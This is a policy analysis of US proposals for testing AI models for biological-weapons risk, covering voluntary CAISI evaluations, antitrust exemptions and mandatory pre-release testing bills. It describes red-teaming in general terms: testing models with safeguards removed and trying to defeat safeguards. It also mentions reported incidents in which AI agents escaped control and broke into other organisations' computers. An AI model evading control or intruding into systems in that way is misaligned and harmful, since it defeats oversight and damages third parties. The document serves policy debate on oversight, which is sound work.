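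Members of Congress who care about biotechnology have mostly used the defence bill for purposes other than studying AI risk. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, lists 13 proposed House amendments in *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process*. They would build manufacturing facilities, set measurement standards, train teachers and protect genetic databases, among other things, but none would order a study of whether AI helps people make weapons.

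Negotiators could still include a study in the final defence text. But as of 16 November, the Congressional Research Service listed S. 4363 only as an introduced bill, and its overview mentions no pandemic preparedness law that incorporated either of the health department bills. The overview describes further action as a matter for the next Congress.

### Two studies the government has already had

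Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required the most relevant studies so far. It gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how AI could help someone develop or produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The department had to consult the Energy Department, AI companies, academics and outside evaluators, and recommend ways of overseeing risky models. The order also required the Defense Department to commission a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government on scientific questions. The study was to examine how AI could increase or reduce biosecurity risks, and whether training AI on the government's own biological data, especially data on pathogens, posed a security problem.

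The order that called for the studies also required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the Commerce Department. The threshold was 10^26 operations of training compute for most models, but only 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. At least on paper, this gave officials a way to learn about models the public had not yet seen, which none of the study bills would do. The order also led to a framework for screening synthetic DNA orders.

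The Department of Homeland Security finished its report on time, in April 2024. It warned that AI could lower barriers for people at every skill level, and that known weaknesses in biological and chemical security rules would add to the danger. The second warning directs attention to laboratories and DNA suppliers as well as AI companies, which a broad study can do but a test of an AI model can't.

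The National Academies published their study, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, in March 2025. President Trump, whose administration had not requested the study, had revoked the order in January.

There is little sign that either study influenced Congress. Markey and Budd reintroduced their strategy bill ten months after Homeland Security finished its report, but the announcement from Markey's office didn't cite the report. The senators relied on the same two pieces of research as in 2023, one about designing toxic compounds with AI and one in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested chatbots, and added only a newspaper report about DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. The Congressional Research Service's November overview discusses neither government study, though it is a short document. Officials may have used the advice without citing it. The later federal policy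 on DNA orders does address one of the weaknesses in physical security, but that doesn't prove the studies influenced it.

### How much a study can settle

Studies of this kind can go out of date quickly. The academies found that no existing AI tool could design a wholly new virus. They weren't wrong at the time, but six months later researchers in California announced their AI-designed bacterial viruses. A legislator who read only the academies' headline finding in late 2025 would have missed this important development.

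The usual way to keep an assessment current is to repeat it. Annual reports, as in H.R. 1736, would reflect new developments within about a year. The two-year cycle in S. 4363 and the four-year cycle of the health strategy would take longer. Findings about what AI models can do go out of date quickly, but an account of which groups want biological weapons, or of which laboratories escape regulation, could stay useful through several generations of models.

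They are also the part that outsiders are least able to produce. ASPR could buy access to a commercial chatbot or download an open-weight model. For open-weight models, the download may be enough, since attackers would use the same files. For a closed model that has not been released, ASPR would have only what the company chose to tell it. A study that began after the release might not finish until the next model was on sale. These limits matter a great deal if the study is meant to catch a dangerous model in time, but not much if it is meant to inform a law that Congress will write over several years.

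None of these bills would automatically trigger testing, restrict a release or even require a hearing if a study found a serious danger. Supporters can reply that elected members should decide what to do with the facts. That argument was stronger in 2023, when the government had no study of its own. It has now had two, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan acknowledges the danger. Anyone who still wants to study the risk first should be able to name the finding that would change their mind about regulation.

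Nobody has given Congress a public estimate of how many people could make a biological weapon with AI's help but not without it, or a ranking of safeguards by how many of those people each would stop. Both would be good subjects for a government study. S. 4363 comes closest to ordering the ranking, and the DNA-screening bill from Cotton and Klobuchar would add a review of biosecurity oversight. The estimate can't come from intelligence files alone, because it depends on experiments with the models. Jassi Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, similarly asked for a targeted risk assessment of biological AI models in her testimony to a House subcommittee (Pannu, 2025, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*). She wanted it done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that works with companies to test AI.

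## Voluntary testing with federal scientists, and the case against a mandate

CAISI, the agency that Pannu wanted to do this work, already tests frontier models (the most capable general AI models) under agreements with their developers. Supporters think that federal experts should examine what new models can do in biology, and that Congress should strengthen this work without forcing any developer to take part. The government can run such tests without a new law, but a company can decline them, and nobody has to act on a worrying result.

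### How a voluntary test works

The first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI.

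The agreements let government evaluators examine models before and after public release, and provide for joint research. In May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some on unreleased models. NIST didn't break the figure down by subject, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes biosecurity as one of the main concerns, along with cybersecurity and chemical weapons.

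Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. A commercial chatbot will usually refuse a question about making a pathogen more dangerous. That refusal shows that the safeguard worked once, but not what the model could do without it. With the safeguards off, testers can measure the ability an attacker would have after defeating them or removing them from an open-weight model. Testers can then restore the safeguards and try to get around them.

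A public report from November 2024 describes biology tests that the US institute and its British counterpart ran on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They gave the model questions about practical research tasks, such as interpreting DNA and protein sequences, and compared its scores with those of human experts. They also tested it with bioinformatics software, because a model that handles a sequence badly by itself may do much better with the right tool. Tests like these measure help with particular tasks, but they don't show whether a person could complete the laboratory work with the model's help. Finding that out takes slower and more expensive experiments.

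Government testers can also draw on knowledge that companies lack. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists members from NIH, the NSA and the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments, among others. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, where an evaluator could ask a model about the specific obstacles that held up a past weapons programme. A company might not know about those obstacles, and couldn't safely write them down if it did.

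The developer and the participating agencies receive feedback, but the public may never learn how a model performed. CAISI's predecessor published its 2024 findings, but the announced terms of the agreements don't commit CAISI to publish its own. Some secrecy is sensible, because an attacker would learn where to start from a detailed account of which dangerous questions a model answered best. But secrecy also prevents most members of Congress from judging whether the arrangement works.

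If the testers find a problem, the developer decides what to do about it. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found a way for an attacker to take over a user's session with ChatGPT Agent, and that the company had fixed it within one business day. OpenAI had every reason to repair that software flaw, but a finding that a model gives excellent advice on growing viruses would be harder to deal with, because the remedy might make the model less useful to honest biologists or delay a profitable release. NIST describes the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to hold back a model's release.

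### What federal policy provides on biology

The renegotiated agreements follow the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan recommends that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with developers and with agencies that have expertise in biological and similar weapons. Its short section on biosecurity recommends that CAISI, the national security agencies and research institutions keep those evaluations up to date.

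The same section is stricter about synthetic DNA. It recommends that federally funded institutions use only suppliers that screen their orders, and it calls for enforcement rather than voluntary assurances. So the administration judged voluntary promises inadequate for DNA suppliers while relying on them for AI developers. The difference can be defended on the grounds that DNA screening has an established method and the government was attaching a condition to its own money, whereas the methods for testing AI models were still developing.

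The June executive order, number 14409, is the best-known measure for voluntary testing, but it doesn't mention biology. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the offer of early government access applies only to those. A model that could help design a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

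NIST has only a consulting role under the order. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) suggests that similar arrangements could emerge for biological and other weapons as the models develop. For now, federal testing in biology depends on CAISI's agreements, which the order doesn't require any company to sign.

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company also promised to have an internal team check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator check them independently, and a board committee oversee the whole process.

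The one-page accord leaves most of the detail to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor and specifies no single test method. Two auditors could therefore approve very different biological safeguards, and nobody could compare their conclusions. But the companies agreed to meet to develop shared standards, which might eventually solve this.

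None of the accord's four layers involves a federal tester, so a company could honour it in full without showing CAISI anything. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but didn't sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but weren't among the companies whose agreements CAISI had announced by May.

The signatories accepted that, as the technology develops, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says that the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The report would be due around 1 February, about four weeks after the new Congress convenes.

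### What Congress could do without compelling anyone

One option is to improve the tests. Under S. 3952, the Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026, NIST would develop standards and evaluation tools, partly to support research and promote innovation. The Congressional Research Service also cites the bill as a way to guard against "unintended use of AI" for developing chemical, biological, radiological and other threats. "Unintended" presumably means not intended by the developer.

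The bill's effect on biosecurity would depend on whether NIST gave biological tests priority over everything else AI developers want measured. Better tests would be as useful to a later mandatory programme as to the current voluntary one, so supporters of a mandate have little reason to oppose them. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version of the bill in 2024, but it expired when that Congress ended.

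Another option is to make it legally safer for developers to cooperate. Suppose one company's testers find a sequence of prompts that gets around its safeguards on pathogen questions and also works on a competitor's chatbot. The company may want to warn the competitor, and both may then want to hold back their next models until they have a fix. But competitors that agree to keep products off the market may violate antitrust law, and a company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

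Two amendments to this year's defence bill would address this. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, drafted the House version, Latta (2026), *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, submitted a very similar one, SA 6561, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on 13 July. Both define an AI security risk to include the potential to "substantially facilitate the development or deployment" of a biological weapon. Both also cover chemical, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons, loss of human control, and theft of a model by a foreign adversary.

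The amendments would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information or help each other in good faith and only to deal with such a risk. They would also let companies agree to delay or limit a model's training, testing or release, if the companies first give the Attorney General written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. The House version would also require notice to the Federal Trade Commission.

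The protection has limits. A company would have to raise the exemption as a defence in court and prove that it qualified. Price-fixing and dividing up a market would remain illegal, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop companies that were acting in bad faith. The notices would be exempt from disclosure under freedom of information law, so the public might never learn that two companies had delayed a model because it gave too much help with pathogens.

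Neither amendment would give federal scientists access to a model or require anyone to test one. They would help most after a test, when a company must decide whether it can afford to act on the result. That would fill a gap in the voluntary system.

Senator Hawley objects to the whole idea. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he answers the companies' request for an exemption with "No to them colluding any further" and proposes making them liable for harm that their AI agents cause. Liability might well make a developer more careful about hacking. It's a weaker deterrent against a pandemic, because the damage could exceed what a company could pay, and a court might struggle to trace the outbreak to a chatbot's advice.

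Neither amendment has become law. The Senate ordered the Schiff and Banks text to lie on the table, which means senators could call it up later, but within days the Senate failed to open debate on the defence bill. It isn't clear whether the House included Latta's text in the version it passed. On 30 September, Hawley was still opposing a proposed antitrust exemption.

### The case against a mandate

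Opponents of compulsory rules often start by arguing that too little is known. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to speed a bill through the Senate that would require an emergency off switch in advanced AI models. Senator Rand Paul's objection was enough to block it. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and he proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study could mean further delay. They were debating loss of control, but Paul's reasoning also applies to biology, where nobody has shown how many attacks a compulsory test would prevent.

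This is a better argument against Kennedy's bill than against a testing law. Congress has good reason to want evidence before it orders a remedy such as an off switch, but testing is a way to get that evidence. Paul himself wants to require review of risky, federally funded pathogen research without waiting for proof that a particular experiment would cause a pandemic.

The objection to a mandate is stronger if voluntary tests already supply the evidence, because a mandate would then add results only from developers that decline to be tested. That might be a small gain if every leading company cooperates. But the companies that volunteer may also be the most careful, and their results would then make the industry look safer than it is.

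Another objection to a mandate is that it would add cost and delay. The June order's opening section says the administration refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Paul worried about how far a mandate would spread, asking, "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" A testing law could mostly avoid that problem by applying only to models above a high level of training compute, as several of the bills do. A hospital's prescription software would not need its own biological weapons test, even if it ran on a large model that needed one.

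The delay is a more serious concern. CAISI did about 40 evaluations between August 2024 and May 2026, or about two a month. If a law required a finished evaluation before every major release, developers might have to queue, which would also delay drug researchers who wanted to use the new models. Congress could let developers release a model if its evaluation wasn't finished by a deadline, but an understaffed agency might then run out of time and let a dangerous model through.

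Many Republicans also fear that compulsory testing would help China. In May, Trump called off the signing of an earlier version of his executive order. He said he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead", according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026). *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (Roll Call, 2026) also attributes the delay to his concerns about regulation.

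A company could keep working on its next model during a few weeks of testing, so the direct harm to American research could be small. Chinese open-weight models are a harder problem because they limit what American testing, voluntary or compulsory, can achieve. If a well-tested American chatbot refuses to help someone, that person could download a Chinese model that no American official has approved. But if the Chinese models are some months behind, testing the best American ones also shows the government what anyone will soon be able to download.

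Compulsory testing might create security risks of its own. Whoever copies a model's trained parameters can run it without the developer's safeguards. If a law made every developer deposit its parameters with one agency, a single theft could expose them all. Collected test results showing which models help most with each step towards a weapon would also be useful to an attacker. The June order addresses this danger even for voluntary access, by requiring protections against hackers and insiders.

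That risk depends much more on how the government tests models, though, than on whether companies have a choice. Evaluators can test a model that stays on the developer's own computers, and Congress could forbid them to copy it. Hazardous findings are harder to avoid because any thorough test produces them, including the tests CAISI runs now, and a mandate would produce more of them.

Another objection is that a law would go out of date. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who favours a "light-touch" approach, has proposed letting companies test and launch AI products free of "outdated or inflexible federal rules", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. In biology, a compute threshold could miss a smaller model that performs as well as a larger one, and a set of test questions stops being useful once every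 model can answer them. CAISI can change its tests from one model to the next, and NIST says the agreements have "the flexibility required to rapidly respond" to advances in AI.

Congress could keep much of this flexibility by naming the danger in law and leaving the test methods to an agency. The defence amendments define biological risk this way, without mentioning compute or any particular type of model. But developers would know less in advance about what they had to do to pass.

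Voluntary oversight has proved unpredictable too. In June the administration used export controls to restrict a new AI model. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) quotes Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complaining that officials were "deciding company by company who gets access". In August, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) announced a letter from five Democratic senators criticising the "opaque standards" for judging whether a model threatens national security. A developer may feel unable to refuse a voluntary test if it fears that officials will use other powers against it. A statute could at least define what the government may demand and give companies a way to appeal.

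The objection most specific to CAISI's work is that a mandate could end the cooperation that good testing depends on. Developers now give CAISI versions of their models without safeguards, and their engineers can explain how a model behaves and where to look for problems. If test results could block a release, a company's lawyers might insist that it provide only what the statute required, and evaluators might learn less despite having a legal right to the model.

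That could happen, but compulsory and voluntary arrangements can also coexist. American aviation has both. The Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new airliner before it carries passengers, and pilots voluntarily report safety problems to a confidential system that NASA runs. Some AI developers also seem willing to accept duties. The Congressional Research Service reports that Anthropic, one of the first two companies to sign an agreement, proposed in June 2026 that frontier developers be required to test for catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency.

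A company can also refuse to sign a voluntary agreement, withhold a particular model or stop taking part when a test becomes inconvenient. The White House calls the accord "morally binding", but Senator Blumenthal said at a hearing that companies could simply choose to stop being "morally bound" (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said of the June order that the companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily" (California Insider, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*).

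Voluntary testing has so far gone better than these critics might have predicted. Anthropic and OpenAI made their agreements under one president and renegotiated them under another, and three more companies have joined. But the agreements have required fairly little of the companies, because the announced terms don't oblige a developer to delay a model. Cooperation will be harder when federal scientists find that a major new model gives serious help with a biological weapon, and its developer has a release date and a competitor close behind.

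## Mandatory government testing before release

Under the voluntary agreements, a developer can decline to submit a model to CAISI for testing, or can submit it and release it regardless of the results. Supporters of a mandate want a federal agency to test the most powerful models itself, and want to bar developers from releasing such models without taking part in the testing. They disagree about whether the agency should also be able to block a release if the model does badly on the tests. The best-known bill in this Congress would not give the agency that power, although some press accounts suggest it would.

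### Why supporters want compulsion

A company that releases a model collects the revenue but would suffer little of the harm if someone used the model to start an epidemic. Most victims would never have been its customers. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore accept more risk than the public would, even if its employees have good intentions.

Competition discourages biological safety testing, because a developer that delays a release to run tests may lose business to one that doesn't. A rule that binds every American developer removes much of that disadvantage, though they may still lose business to foreign competitors.

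Supporters also cite the government's intelligence on weapons programmes. This supports having the government test models more than it supports making the tests mandatory, because CAISI's agreements already allow classified testing. Mandatory testing would add access to every covered model, including any that a developer would prefer not to submit.

A company can abandon a voluntary promise. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for a law that would empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. They also wanted evaluations to be compulsory and independent, and states to remain free to add stricter rules.

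The letter relies on that summer's incidents, in which AI agents escaped control and broke into other organisations' computers, and it doesn't mention biology. The incidents give reason to doubt that companies can control and police their own models, but they don't show how much a model would help someone grow a virus. The signatories also didn't specify who should run the evaluations, so they might accept private auditors.

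The argument about who bears the burden depends on the size of the risk. If today's models give little practical help with biological weapons, releasing them untested does the public little harm, and a testing mandate would mostly provide reassurance.

### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. It would cover any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

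Developers of these systems would have to take part in a new evaluation programme at the Energy Department, whose national laboratories already do classified weapons work. On request, developers would have to hand over the system's code, training data, trained parameters and details of how they built it. The bill forbids anyone to release a covered system without meeting these duties. Release includes selling access to a model and publishing its parameters for download. Violators would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

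The programme would offer standardised, classified tests of how likely each system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". Testers would have to try to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards, using methods at least as clever as those real attackers are likely to use. Their red teams, who play the attackers, would need expertise comparable to that of "sophisticated malicious actors". Each developer would get a formal report on the risks.

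Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on standards, certification and licensing. The secretary would update the plan every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress empirical data for later decisions. The study bills have a similar purpose, but this bill would also let the people doing the study demand the models.

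### No mention of biology, and no passing score

The bill covers biological weapons without using the words "biology" or "biological". Its definition of an adverse AI incident includes "a risk of weaponization" by a foreign adversary, a foreign terrorist organisation or "another adversary of the United States Government".

That list fits an enemy state or a group such as al-Qaeda. It fits less well an amateur with a grudge and no foreign ties, who is the most common worry about chatbots. Officials could read "another adversary" broadly, and a test of whether a model helps with biological attacks would be much the same whoever the attacker was. But nothing requires them to run one. The bill defines loss of human control in seven parts and doesn't define weaponization, so a department short of staff could concentrate on loss of control and still claim to have followed the text. Congress could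 fix this by adding the word "biological" to the definition.

The bill also sets no passing score. Developers must participate and supply what the department requests, but the bill doesn't state that a bad result blocks release. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, nevertheless described the bill as requiring "testing and approval". A later Reason article, *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), claimed that the department could nationalise a technology it judged too dangerous. The bill only tells the programme to develop options for Congress, "including potential nationalization", in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. It uses that term for AI that can match or exceed people at most tasks and might escape their control. Congress would have to pass another law to nationalise the technology.

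Supporters have described the bill more accurately. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, refers to developers submitting product information before release. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a favourable analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, also presents the bill as a disclosure requirement.

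Still, the critics' reading has some basis, because the bill doesn't define "participate". A developer could argue that it has participated once it has supplied everything the department asked for, and could then release the model before anyone tested it. The department could answer that participation lasts until the tests are finished. With no deadline for finishing them, officials could then hold a model back indefinitely without finding it dangerous. The bill provides no appeal, so a court would have to settle the dispute.

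The bill does not clearly forbid a developer from releasing a new model even after testers report that it gives excellent advice on growing a dangerous virus and that its safeguards are easy to defeat. A developer that ignored a written federal warning would take a considerable legal and political risk, and officials might turn to other powers. They did so in June, when export controls halted access to two Anthropic models from the 12th until the end of the month. But a company that would yield to that kind of pressure might well have cooperated without a mandate.

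S. 2938 also would not satisfy the coalition's main demand, because it sets no safety standard that a model has to meet. The Energy Department would only recommend standards.

### A review office that could refuse a release

An older bill addressed both omissions. Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four colleagues from both parties introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed about two weeks later. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official.

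The bill covers models above the same threshold of 10^26 operations if they are general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry or a few other fields. The threshold leaves out smaller biological models. The office could require tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and its staff would have to include biotechnology experts.

Within a year, the office would design a test that compares what a model makes possible with a "baseline risk", which the bill defines as a person's ability to create one of these threats without access to a covered frontier model. This would write uplift into law, but the bill doesn't say whether the person is a beginner or a trained virologist, and the same model might greatly increase what the beginner could do while adding almost nothing for the virologist. The baseline also excludes every covered model, so a new model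 could show a large increase in risk even if it was no more helpful than one already on sale, in which case withholding it would protect hardly anyone.

Under S. 5616, the developer would run the test itself and send the results to the office, with written notice that it wanted to release the model. The office would then have 90 days to open a review, ask for more material and judge whether the developer had done enough to prevent dangerous outputs. The bill would give the government more power over a release than S. 2938 would, but a smaller role in testing.

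If the remaining danger was too great, the office could prohibit the release. It would have to explain why, and the developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the commerce secretary, each of which could take another 90 days. A developer that went through the initial review, the second review and the appeal might wait nine months. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could face up to ten years in prison, and other violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day.

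The bill forbids releasing a model that the office has prohibited, but it doesn't expressly make the developer wait while the office decides. The commerce secretary could set timelines by regulation, and would need to, because a prohibition is of little use once people have downloaded the model.

Under Romney's bill, S. 5616, the office has to find that a risk is "insufficiently mitigated" before it can act. The Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action* proposes stricter licensing, under which developers would have to prove that a model is suitable for release. The difference matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be in biology, because the model would then probably be released under Romney's bill but probably not under the institute's scheme.

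Anthropic's proposal would make a refusal much harder than either of the others would. According to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the company has circulated a draft under which only a federal judge could suspend a model. The judge would have to find that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control posed an imminent threat of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Imminence would be hard to show for biological risk, because a test can show that a model would be useful to an attacker but not that an attacker exists or is about to act.

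### Access without approval

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a compromise in July 2026. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) described his bill, S. 5061, as mandatory government testing. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would require a developer to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its trained parameters, at least 21 days before release. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* that the government would not have to approve the release and the developer would not have to fix anything.

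Warner's bill covers models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. It sets no compute threshold. A new board at NIST would determine which abilities count, and until it finished, a developer might not know whether the law applied.

Biology may also get less attention than hacking. The officials who would choose the board's government members come from Commerce, NIST, the NSA, the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency, and none come from the health department. The threat information the board would receive under the bill is about cybersecurity.

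| | Hawley and Blumenthal (S. 2938) | Romney (S. 5616) | Warner (S. 5061) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations, if general-purpose or built for certain risky fields | Those good at tasks that pose a serious risk |
| Who does the testing | Energy Department | Developer, with a government-designed test | NSA, which must get access |
| Biological risk | Implied by "weaponization" | Named | Implied by "public health" |
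| Timing | No deadline for tests | Review within 90 days | Access 21 days before release |
| Power to refuse release after a bad result | None stated | Yes | None |
| Daily fine | At least $1 million | Up to $1 million | At least $100,000 |

### The push for a vote in September 2026

Hawley and Blumenthal don't seem to have published a revised version of their bill, S. 2938. PolicyRisk lists Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, as a cosponsor from 19 March 2026. That month she also drafted her own AI bill, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence* act, which covers subjects ranging from chatbots for children to copyright. Its sixth part has section headings that match those of S. 2938, including "obligation to participate" and "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program".

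In mid-September, after the summer's hacking incidents and public warnings from AI company employees, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). They too based their case on the hacking. Mike Johnson, the Republican House speaker, signalled that the chamber would not act before its six-week recess, and Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. There is no sign that the Senate held the vote.

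Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes talks on a separate proposal between Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and could send government auditors to test its products. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block a release. A developer could challenge that decision in federal court, an option S. 5616 did not expressly provide.

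The coalition wrote its letter during these talks, and its plea for state laws directly conflicted with the draft. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move* reports that Cruz has since said he hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress. Maria Cantwell, who will probably replace him as head of the Commerce Committee, published her own framework for such risks in October.

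### Enough testers, and enough time

Mandatory testing needs people who understand both AI models and dangerous pathogens, can get security clearances, and will work for a government salary. AI companies want to hire many of the same people. S. 5616 would have let its office fill up to 50 posts outside the normal civil service rules and pay scales. It would also have authorised $50 million, though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. S. 2938 authorises no money and creates no special hiring powers, but requires a working programme within 90 days.

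The testing workload under S. 2938 could also grow quickly. The bill's duties apply to anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system, which might include a company that adapts a large open-weight model for its own customers. As training compute gets cheaper, more developers will cross a fixed threshold each year. The bill doesn't specify whether every new version of a model needs another test. If every version does, a developer that had repaired faulty biological safeguards might have to keep selling the old version while the new one awaited testing.

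An agency could give every model a short test and save longer tests for models that do unusually well. S. 5616 would allow this because its office may choose which models to review. The 21 days in Warner's bill should be enough to test a model on a set of biology questions and try to break its safeguards, but that isn't enough time to recruit beginners, give some of them the model and observe how they perform in a laboratory. Such laboratory trials, the most informative kind of test, would therefore require a longer wait unless developers give access well before they plan to release.

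Secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to tell a necessary delay from a careless one. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that advocacy groups have already asked the government to disclose how it conducts its current voluntary reviews of models, and that one organisation has sued to obtain the framework. Under S. 5616, the office would have told Congress each year how many reviews it had done and how they turned out. An agency could publish those figures without revealing any dangerous biological information.

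Even a good test will miss problems, because millions of users will try prompts that the testers didn't think of. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford University, who says that testing before release "is important, but it is not enough" and wants it combined with reports of harmful events afterwards. S. 2938 has no system for such reports, but Warner's bill has a voluntary one, through which officials could learn that users had found a way around a model's safeguards on pathogens.

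According to MIRI's analysis, S. 2938 doesn't require disclosure before a developer trains a model or uses it internally. This gap matters less for biological weapons than for loss of control, because the main worry with biological weapons is amateurs, who can't use a model before it is released. An employee or someone who stole the model could still use it.

### Open-weight models

Testing before release is most valuable for open-weight models, which developers can't recall. Both S. 2938 and S. 5616 explicitly count open-source release as deployment. But S. 2938 would let a developer that had participated in testing publish its model even if the tests found it was very dangerous. The Energy Department would know about the danger but could do little about it under the bill.

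S. 5616 could stop the release of an open-weight model, but reviewers would have to decide whether the developer had "sufficiently mitigated" the danger even though users can remove many of the safeguards. A reviewer concerned about this might reject any open-weight model with strong biological abilities, however careful its developer had been. That would prevent some misuse but also deprive university laboratories of models they could run and adapt themselves. Developers might do better to leave dangerous material out of the training data, since users can't simply switch that protection off, though this could make the model less useful for legitimate biology.

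S. 5616 would be harder to enforce against foreign developers. It covers any sufficiently large model that Americans can use, wherever its developer is, so the office could legally prohibit a Chinese open-weight model. But the government would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets, and by the time it tried, people would already have copied the files. Testing delays in the United States could also make Chinese models more attractive. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office warns that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" to American models already encourages customers to choose Chinese ones. A published test with a firm deadline would be more predictable, but an American company that needed a model before testing finished could still download a Chinese one.

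## Mandatory assessment by developers, checked by licensed private bodies

A federal agency would struggle to hire the biologists and AI engineers it needs to test every powerful model itself. Alternatively, developers, who know their models best, could do the testing, and private specialist bodies could check the work under a federal licence. These bodies could pay market salaries and monitor a developer all year instead of arriving a few weeks before a release. The weakness of this approach is that each developer would choose its own examiner.

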